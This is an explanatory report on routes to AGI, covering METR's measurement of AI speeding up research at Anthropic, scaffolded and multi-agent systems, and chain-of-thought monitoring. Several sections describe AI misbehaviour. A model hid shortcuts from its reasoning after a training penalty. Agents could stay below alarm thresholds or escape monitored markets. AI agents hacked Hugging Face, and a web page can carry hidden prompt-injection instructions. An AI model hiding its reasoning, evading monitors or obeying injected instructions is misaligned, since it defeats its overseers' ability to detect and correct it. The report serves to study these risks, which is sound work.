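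Conitzer describes three levels that AI self-improvement could reach if it doesn't stall. At the first, AI would become much better at digital tasks such as hacking and proving theorems. At the second, it would also run factories and robots, for reasons people could still follow. At the third, it would use concepts people can't grasp, so even an AI that asked people for guidance couldn't get useful answers. He compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better network security might be enough for the first level but would do little about the third. Conitzer doesn't know of a good way to predict which level to expect, so he thinks nobody can yet say that self-improvement is safe.

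He also asks whether two rivals would start the process anyway. Each gains a benefit of 1 from starting its own project, and each project does expected damage r to both sides. The outcome depends on whether a second project adds to the danger:

| Expected damage r | Two projects do twice the damage | A second project adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
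| Between ½ and 1 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The middle case on the left is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by starting, regardless of what the other does. The bottom case on the right is a Stag Hunt, in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. The Stag Hunt applies if, for example, one project is enough to destroy everything, so a second can't make things worse.

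In the Stag Hunt, a player's choice depends heavily on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. With r = 1.5, starting always leaves a player with −0.5. Holding back leaves it with 0 if the rival also holds back and −1.5 if the rival starts, so a player should hold back only if it thinks the rival's chance of starting is below one in three. If a player that falls behind loses a further 1, because a small lead may become decisive, the chance has to be below one in five. Conitzer finds it strange that both sides would start when neither wants to be first. His explanation is that companies are used to everyone pressing ahead with less dangerous AI, so they expect everyone to press ahead with this too.

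## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Growth models can't measure how much AI is helping AI research in practice. Companies can count the code their staff produce or ask staff how much AI helps, but neither method measures whether the resulting models are improving faster. In November 2026 METR published an attempt to measure that improvement at Anthropic. Researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up it found comes from AI.

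### Code output and self-reports

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because a line count doesn't measure quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure implies for research, in an analysis that some colleagues disagree with. Kwa (2026) treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, then

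change in output = (change in code)^0.5

Writing eight times as much code produces about 2.8 times the output. That figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up the less important code, and to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

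Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR began a second trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many more developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason (METR, 2026). The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and probably underestimated its effect.

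In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building a dashboard for their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

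In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report.

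For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this happened. Most described coding assistants gradually turning into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would come next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use.

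The sample probably leans towards people who take self-improvement seriously. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to an interview, and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on the subject.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast the models themselves improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

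METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

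The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including more internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress continued at its old rate apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

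Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what caused it.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the figure just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning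 threshold in the company's safety policy.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

The first step separates researchers' discoveries from the growth in training compute. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same capability for less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose multipliers normally account for a fraction q of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If overall progress becomes s times faster, researchers must be finding multipliers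 m times faster, where

m = 1 + (s − 1)/q

With s = 2, m is 3 if multipliers normally account for half of progress, and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 for m, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues give growth rates of fourfold a year for training compute and tenfold for effective compute, which imply that the multipliers' share of progress, q, is about 0.4 and m is 3.5. Calculating m this way also assumes that a steady rise in the benchmark index means steady growth in effective compute.

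The second step converts faster discoveries into faster researchers. Cotra gives labour and R&D compute equal weight:

m = (labour uplift)^0.5 × (increase in R&D compute above its old trend)^0.5

Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve with it. If R&D compute stays on its old trend, the uplift is m², or between 4 and 9. Cotra compares an uplift of ten to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

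The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. If m is 2.5, the required uplift starts at 6.25. If each doubling in the efficiency of the methods makes the next improvement 41% harder to find (β = 0.5 in the growth model), one extra doubling from AI raises the required uplift to 12.5, and two raise it to 25.

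Cotra estimates "maybe" ten but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve from internal models. That is close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports of this kind proved unreliable in METR's trial.

### More experiments as an explanation

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects the assumption that R&D compute stayed on its old trend. When AI lets researchers write and launch many more experiments, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to run those experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in R&D compute.

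Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, 55% of the speed-up comes from labour and 45% from compute. This split divides the 80% that METR attributes to AI into 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute. METR had already attributed the other 20% to other causes.

How much faster researchers must be also depends on the amount of R&D compute. The table applies the first two steps of Cotra's conversion to METR's figures, with q set to one-half. In this calculation, all of the acceleration comes from AI and R&D compute, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is left out.

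| Overall speed-up | Multipliers found faster by | Labour uplift if R&D compute stays on trend | Labour uplift if R&D compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 4.8 | 23 | 4.8 |

Kwa's calculation is a rough check on METR's main estimate. If researchers produce 2.8 times as much and R&D compute stays on trend, Greenblatt's model implies that they find multipliers about 1.8 times faster. Overall progress would then be about 1.4 times faster, well below METR's estimate. If R&D compute were also 2.8 times its trend level, overall progress would be 1.9 times faster, which matches the estimate.

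This only weakly supports Tadepalli. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and assumed AI helped only with coding. By October, researchers had newer models and may have been getting more help with the rest of their work.

Public data don't show how much R&D compute Anthropic used, so Tadepalli infers the increase from the company's incentives. Extra chips cost money, or have to be diverted from training runs and paying customers. If labour uplift were tenfold but Anthropic had only doubled its R&D compute relative to trend, labour would account for 80% of their combined effect instead of 55%.

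Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But steady growth, even at fourfold a year, can't explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's argument requires R&D compute to have grown faster than before, and total spending doesn't show whether it did.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made experiments so easy to launch, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. If both count as effects of AI, METR's 80% could be right even if Tadepalli is right about the compute. The distinction between labour and compute matters more for forecasts. The next model may be enough to continue the acceleration if it came mostly from better AI labour, but if it also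 required extra R&D compute, Anthropic will have to keep finding more chips.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

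Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

These statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so that DeepMind would progress 30% more slowly than before without AI, and AI makes up exactly that difference. The index would keep rising at its old rate, so the company would see no acceleration, but AI would be responsible for 30% of its progress. The interview also took place a month later and may have been about newer models.

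DeepMind's steady pace doesn't contradict METR's findings either. DeepMind and Anthropic have different models and may use them differently in research. They also use different indexes. METR's result depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate as one reason its estimate might be too high, since part of the acceleration could then be a return to normal.

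We can't determine from the public evidence which of these explanations is right. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than the index, because it comes from an interview about his company's own products, while the index measures a trend.

### A feedback loop or better tools

If AI were a fixed tool, adopting it would give researchers a lasting productivity gain, but progress would gradually slow again as ideas got harder to find. In a feedback loop, each generation of AI helps researchers more than the one before.

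The evidence from Anthropic looks more like a feedback loop. Kwa reports that code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Self-reported uplift rose from a factor of about four in March to about twelve in the autumn, though Anthropic collected the later figure informally. Staff could have learned to use the same tools better, but the company was also getting stronger models throughout this period, so better AI is probably helping Anthropic build better AI.

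It is much less clear that this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. METR finds that progress has been faster since October 2025 than before. A self-accelerating loop would have to keep raising that rate, and one year of noisy benchmark data is too little to tell whether it will. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds.

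Trends can also get steeper without AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability fit a pattern of a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, after which those models improved two to three times faster than others. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Around the same time, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute when running models, which could explain the faster trend. These changes had already begun during METR's comparison period, so they don't directly explain the later doubling, but another change in method could have had a similar effect.

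A loop that runs without people would also need AI to make good decisions about research. AI is already very good at reaching goals set by others. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

Anthropic also tested judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asking models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's decision 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic chose moments when the human decision had room for improvement, so the test doesn't show that models generally have better judgement than researchers.

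*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At Anthropic, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

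So people still direct the process, and a shortage of good research ideas could slow it down. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli's point about R&D compute is consistent with this if Anthropic can keep adding chips.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. If AI's share of the work kept rising and progress kept accelerating while R&D compute stayed on its old trend, that would be good evidence that AI labour alone can drive the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If progress sped up only when companies also added chips for experiments, the loop would depend on how fast they could get more chips.

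## General intelligence from tools, memory and teams of agents

A language model can write a command that deletes a file, but another program, which is part of the scaffold, has to run it. If scaffolding can produce general intelligence, it could arrive even if the models themselves improved slowly.

### How a scaffold makes an agent

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find out why a website is slow. The scaffold, which is ordinary software, puts the request into a prompt along with a list of tools and instructions for using them. The model continues the text, usually with some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as one that reads the server's log. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The next output might be a request to change a setting and measure the speed. The cycle continues until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold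 reaches a limit on time or money.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, point out that this arrangement is now standard. The UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software includes a ready-made agent that reasons, acts and observes in this way. The agent can run system commands and Python programs inside an isolated environment, so it can write itself new tools during a job.

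A model's weights usually don't change while it works, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once. To give it a memory, the scaffold saves notes and files, searches them when they might be useful, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. An agent that seems to remember last week's conversation may therefore be reading notes about it.

The scaffold can also include other agents as tools. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that writes a financial report. An orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, asks one agent to find news and company filings. Another extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. The orchestrator then combines the results. Since each agent reads only what it needs, the team can handle more material than one model could read at once.

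Checking and repeating work can make an agent much more reliable. Ding and Wang consider an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to verifying delivery. If each step independently works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. Now suppose the scaffold notices every failed step and repeats it once, with the same chance of success. Each step then works 99% of the time and the whole purchase 94%, with no change to the model. This estimate is optimistic, because a model often fails twice for the same reason, and repeating a step can't undo a payment to the wrong supplier.

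### Releasing ability or creating it

People make two claims about scaffolds. The modest claim is that a scaffold lets a model use more of the ability it already has. For example, a model that writes good programs with occasional errors will do better once it can run them and fix the errors. The ambitious claim is that the combined system of model and scaffold can do things that none of its parts can do alone, and that a good enough system would be generally intelligent.

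Scaffolding is a separate route to AGI only if the ambitious claim is true. If scaffolds merely release ability the model already has, AGI still requires a good enough model. But even if only this modest claim is true, tests of a bare model are misleading because they miss the ability that scaffolds would release.

A system can do more than any of its parts can alone. In the theory of computation, a small table of rules can run any computer program if it has an unlimited tape to write on, but not without one. Companies build airliners that no employee could design alone. But these examples don't show that today's models, suitably combined, would be generally intelligent. If every agent lacks the same thing, such as the learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing, adding more agents may not supply it.

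### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a version of the ambitious claim before companies sold agents built on language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single mind that pursues its own goals.

Drexler writes in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that "Automated service development is general intelligence". In his account, research and development produces AI systems, which perform tasks for people. He calls these tasks services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over. AI services would then include developing new services, so whenever someone needed an ability that didn't exist yet, the system could build it.

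On this view, general intelligence belongs to the whole system, and no single agent needs to have it. AI tools help people build better AI tools, so there is still a feedback loop, but no agent has to rewrite itself. Drexler's example of a safe service is a translation system, which could translate better than any person and know a great deal about the world while doing nothing except translate.

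Drexler also argues that a general agent would offer no compelling value over a collection of services. Language models have weakened this argument. One model can translate, write code and plan a project, so developers don't need to assemble a broad system from many narrow ones. Companies also now sell agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision. Drexler's view fits better with how businesses use these models, since they often limit a general model to one job through its prompt, extra training and the tools they give it.

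Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors new abilities, and make products more addictive. He also says researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

### Patchwork AGI

Drexler mostly describes systems that people design. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider how general intelligence might emerge from a network of agents without anyone planning it. They call the result a patchwork AGI, a group of agents that together could do any task people routinely do, although no single agent is an AGI.

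Their explanation begins with the uneven abilities of individual agents, which can reason like a doctoral student about one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Scaffolds often make this unevenness worse. A scaffold designed for legal work may improve an agent's performance in law but harm it elsewhere, making the agent a specialist. Cost also encourages specialization, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough.

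Specialist agents can combine their skills only if they can find and understand one another. Standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol make this easier. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse if connecting them remains expensive. If the cost falls to nearly zero, the network could grow faster than its safety measures.

The network's ability could also rise suddenly if a new orchestrator were much better at dividing up work and choosing agents. The network might not have an orchestrator at all if agents could buy skills directly from one another. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow or physical jobs while AI agents set the goals.

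Such a system would arrive unannounced, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems, across many kinds of work, that no member can solve alone. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that communicate heavily with one another.

This is a plausible account of how a network could become more capable than its members, but it doesn't establish that the network's ability would become general. Part of the evidence is also out of date. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours, whereas the best ones now often finish tasks that take a day or more. As individual agents become more general, they leave fewer gaps for a patchwork to fill. The argument about cost would still hold, because a cheap specialist can be the better purchase.

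### Tests with the model held fixed

The obvious way to separate the two claims is to keep the same model and change what surrounds it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did this on a small scale. They gave a coding agent up to four rounds to solve each of 55 real software problems. In one version, the agent started each round with no information about its last attempt. In another, it saw its previous code, and in a third, it also saw which tests that code had failed. They ran each version five times with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet.

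| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, if passing 60% of the tests is enough | 44–49% | 85–89% |
| Problems solved, if the code must pass every test | 29–38% | 71–75% |
| Average gain in score in rounds two, three and four | 0.097, 0.036, 0.033 | 0.156, 0.068, 0.029 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of feedback. Changing the model made far more difference than changing the feedback, but the experiment was too small to show that feedback is useless. It had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and a reliable test would need seven to nine times as many problems. The agent also had the same tools in every version, so the results give little evidence of what better tools or memory would add. The shrinking gains are also hard to interpret because the problems left for later rounds were harder.

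Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe another 2026 comparison, in which a model designed its own process for improving its work. A strong model did better with its own process than with ones people had designed in advance, but a medium model did worse. How much a scaffold adds may therefore depend on whether the model is good enough to use it.

Adding agents doesn't automatically help. If several agents attempt a problem and the scaffold picks the best answer, the result can't be better than the best answer one of them could have produced alone. A majority vote can do better, but it gets every problem right only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each one. In the experiment, a majority of 30 agents failed on 23 of the 55 problems, and every round included at least one problem that none of them solved. The agents all used models from one company and similar prompts, so a more varied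 team might do better.

These results apply to agents that each attempt the whole job. In the financial report, the agents do different parts, and one can supply what another lacks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against running many copies of the same agent than against a patchwork of specialists.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, which they haven't run. Researchers would start with a model that has no tools, then let it run tests, then search code, and finally write new tools and keep them. At each stage they would measure coverage, the share of problems the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If coverage stayed flat, the scaffold would only be making the agent faster or more reliable. If it rose, that would be evidence that the scaffold let the agent solve new problems. Even then, the model might have been able to solve some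 of them without tools, but too rarely for the researchers to have seen it.

### Risks that appear after release

#### An unchanged model can become more capable

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use some simple mathematics to explain why freezing a model's weights doesn't freeze what an agent can do. Let V₀ be the quality of an agent's first attempt and B the best quality it can reach. If each round of revision adds a gain η, then

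η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If B stays fixed, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. For example, if V₀ = 0.6 and B = 0.8, future gains can't total more than 0.2. But B depends on which changes the agent can make and check, and a new tool can increase the number of those changes. Suppose a test sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to an agent's repairs, so the agent can't tell whether they work. It writes a small program that isolates the fault and keeps the program for later rounds. It can then check repairs that it previously had to guess about.

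Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that every model has a limit that no scaffold can overcome. If so, an agent with frozen weights must eventually stop improving, but its progress until then could be fast or uneven. Nobody has measured this limit, or how far a scaffold can raise an agent's ability before the agent reaches it.

In the data from real work, progress does level off. Across 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, developers and their agents tended to change less code with each update. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools show the same trend, so the pattern may simply reflect how people edit.

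Companies already test their models with strong scaffolds, but they mostly retest after more training, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object to this timing. Google DeepMind retests at the end of a post-training run. Anthropic retests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's rules also cover agents that substantially advance what AI can do. An agent that rewrites its own tools between assessments might still go unnoticed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want auditors to check whether the scaffold is expanding itself, as well as whether the weights have changed.

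#### Harmless parts can combine

Training each model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much when no single request looks harmful. Suppose one agent lists the software that a company uses, another finds which versions have known flaws, and a third writes programs that test for those flaws. Security staff often make such requests, so none of the agents should refuse, but someone who collects the results could have much of what an attack requires.

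When something goes wrong, it may also be unclear who is responsible. The company that trained the model, the one that wrote the scaffold, the seller of a tool and the user may all have acted reasonably. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". Corporate law offers a partial solution, since courts can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault, but a loose network of agents has no single owner to hold liable. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose giving every agent an unforgeable digital identity linked to a person or company.

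#### Agents can interact in ways nobody designed

Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, just by observing the market. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents could coordinate on more harmful strategies in the same way. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face have already coordinated in a way nobody planned. An attacker can also hide instructions on a web page, which an agent then mistakes for trustworthy information and acts on.

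These interactions would still be dangerous if AGI came from scaling, because companies would run many connected copies of a powerful model. Unexpectedly finding new abilities in an old model depends much more on scaffolding. If scaffolds added little, a careful test before release would stay accurate for longer.

### A controlled market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market. All connections to the outside world would pass through monitored gates. Agents would build reputations and leave deposits that they lose if they misbehave, and trading would halt automatically if activity rose too quickly. An agent that runs code might have to pass a checkpoint before asking another agent for private data. The proposal supplements the market with minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and laws and insurance.

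Overseers can record what agents send to one another, which is easier than working out what is happening inside a single network. But the market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and agents could escape through any connection that allows this. People who approve important actions could be overwhelmed or manipulated. Agents might learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some thresholds secret. Safety checks also cost money, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage unless customers will pay more for certified ones.

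Tomašev and colleagues say that many of these measures still need to be developed. Ding and Wang observe that the major laboratories have already released agents that act on ordinary websites. Somebody would have to persuade or force the owners of these agents to move them into a controlled market. The proposal is much stronger on how that market would work than on how to get agents into it.

### Plans people can read

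The main safety benefit claimed for scaffolds is that their parts communicate in ordinary language, so people can read an agent's instructions, notes and messages to other agents. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer or action. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe reading this reasoning as an opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave, but warn that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

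The benefit depends on the model needing to write down its reasoning to do anything complicated, and on it not being too good at choosing what that reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines both conditions.

Wang and colleagues found that models can do more without written reasoning when the pretrained model has lower perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express the loss in the scaling laws, so it also falls as developers add compute and data. Scaling therefore tends to erode the safety benefit, because better prediction makes a model both more capable and less dependent on reasoning that people can read.

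Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) objects to OpenAI's work on a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking, and argues that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

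The evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with further training after pretraining. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. The effect may depend on the kind of training, so OpenAI's reassuring result might not hold for newer models. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

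#### Google's accidental penalty

A training mistake at Google shows how developers can make a model's written reasoning less revealing without meaning to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

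OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's investigation, some of the AI graders that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning had access to the reasoning of the models they were scoring, and Anthropic has also graded reasoning by accident. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis, so giving graders access to the reasoning doesn't always do the damage that Google found.

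It may also be possible to repair the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra stage of training that encourages a model to include more information in its reasoning about what it will do. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It substantially restored readable reasoning in models that researchers had deliberately damaged and also improved monitoring of undamaged ones. It may not work as well on a model that hardly needs written reasoning, because such a model doesn't have to put its real plan into words.

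Scaffolds keep some of their advantage even if chains of thought become uninformative, because agents still have to send each other messages and request tools, and software can record both. But a network might exchange far more text than people can read. In a patchwork AGI, the whole plan might also not appear in any document, so a reader could understand every agent's part and still miss what the network was doing.

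### Whether better models replace scaffolds

One objection to the scaffolding route is that each generation of models learns to do what earlier models needed scaffolds for. Developers once had to prompt models to reason step by step, and later used reinforcement learning to train them to do it unprompted. Models could likewise learn to plan, divide up a job and check for errors without a scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' results fit this view, because the stronger model solved far more problems than the weaker one whatever feedback it received. They advise programmers to upgrade the model before adding more agents. If they are right, a clever scaffold mostly gives people early access to abilities that the next model will have without it.

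Gary Marcus, by contrast, sees scaffolds as symbolic AI, which makes the success of agents evidence that larger neural networks weren't enough. This is a fair objection to the claim that a text predictor needs only more compute and data. It is a weaker objection to the claim that scaling will produce AGI, because a scaffold may be little more than a set of tools for an intelligent model, and using a calculator doesn't make a person less intelligent.

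The two views lead to different predictions. If models learn to do what their scaffolds do, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a simple loop should shrink with each generation. If scaffolds supply something neural networks lack, the advantage should persist on hard problems, however large the model. The staged experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose could test this if researchers repeated it with several generations of models.

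Training can't replace everything in a scaffold, though. A model's weights don't contain today's entries in a company's database, and no model can move money until someone connects it to a bank. Even if future models do all their own planning, people will still decide what to connect them to, and the harm an AI system can do depends partly on those connections.

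## Evidence that separates the four routes

AI systems have become far more capable since 2020, and people who favour any of the four routes can cite this as evidence. On the scaling route, capability rises because developers keep adding compute. Better scaffolds would also raise it, as would AI that helps with research. Even people who think an algorithm is missing expect language models to improve for a while. An observation favours one route over the others only if it is more likely on that route.

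### How much an observation can tell us

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

P(route | observation) = P(route) × P(observation | route) / P(observation)

Suppose exactly one route supplies the decisive step to AGI, and each starts with a 25% probability of being that route. The table applies the rule to two observations separately. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Route | Chance it gave to rising capability | Its probability afterwards | Chance it gave to gains that mostly need more compute | Its probability afterwards |
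|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 90% | 26% | 80% | 38% |
| Missing algorithm | 75% | 22% | 50% | 24% |
| Recursive self-improvement | 90% | 26% | 40% | 19% |
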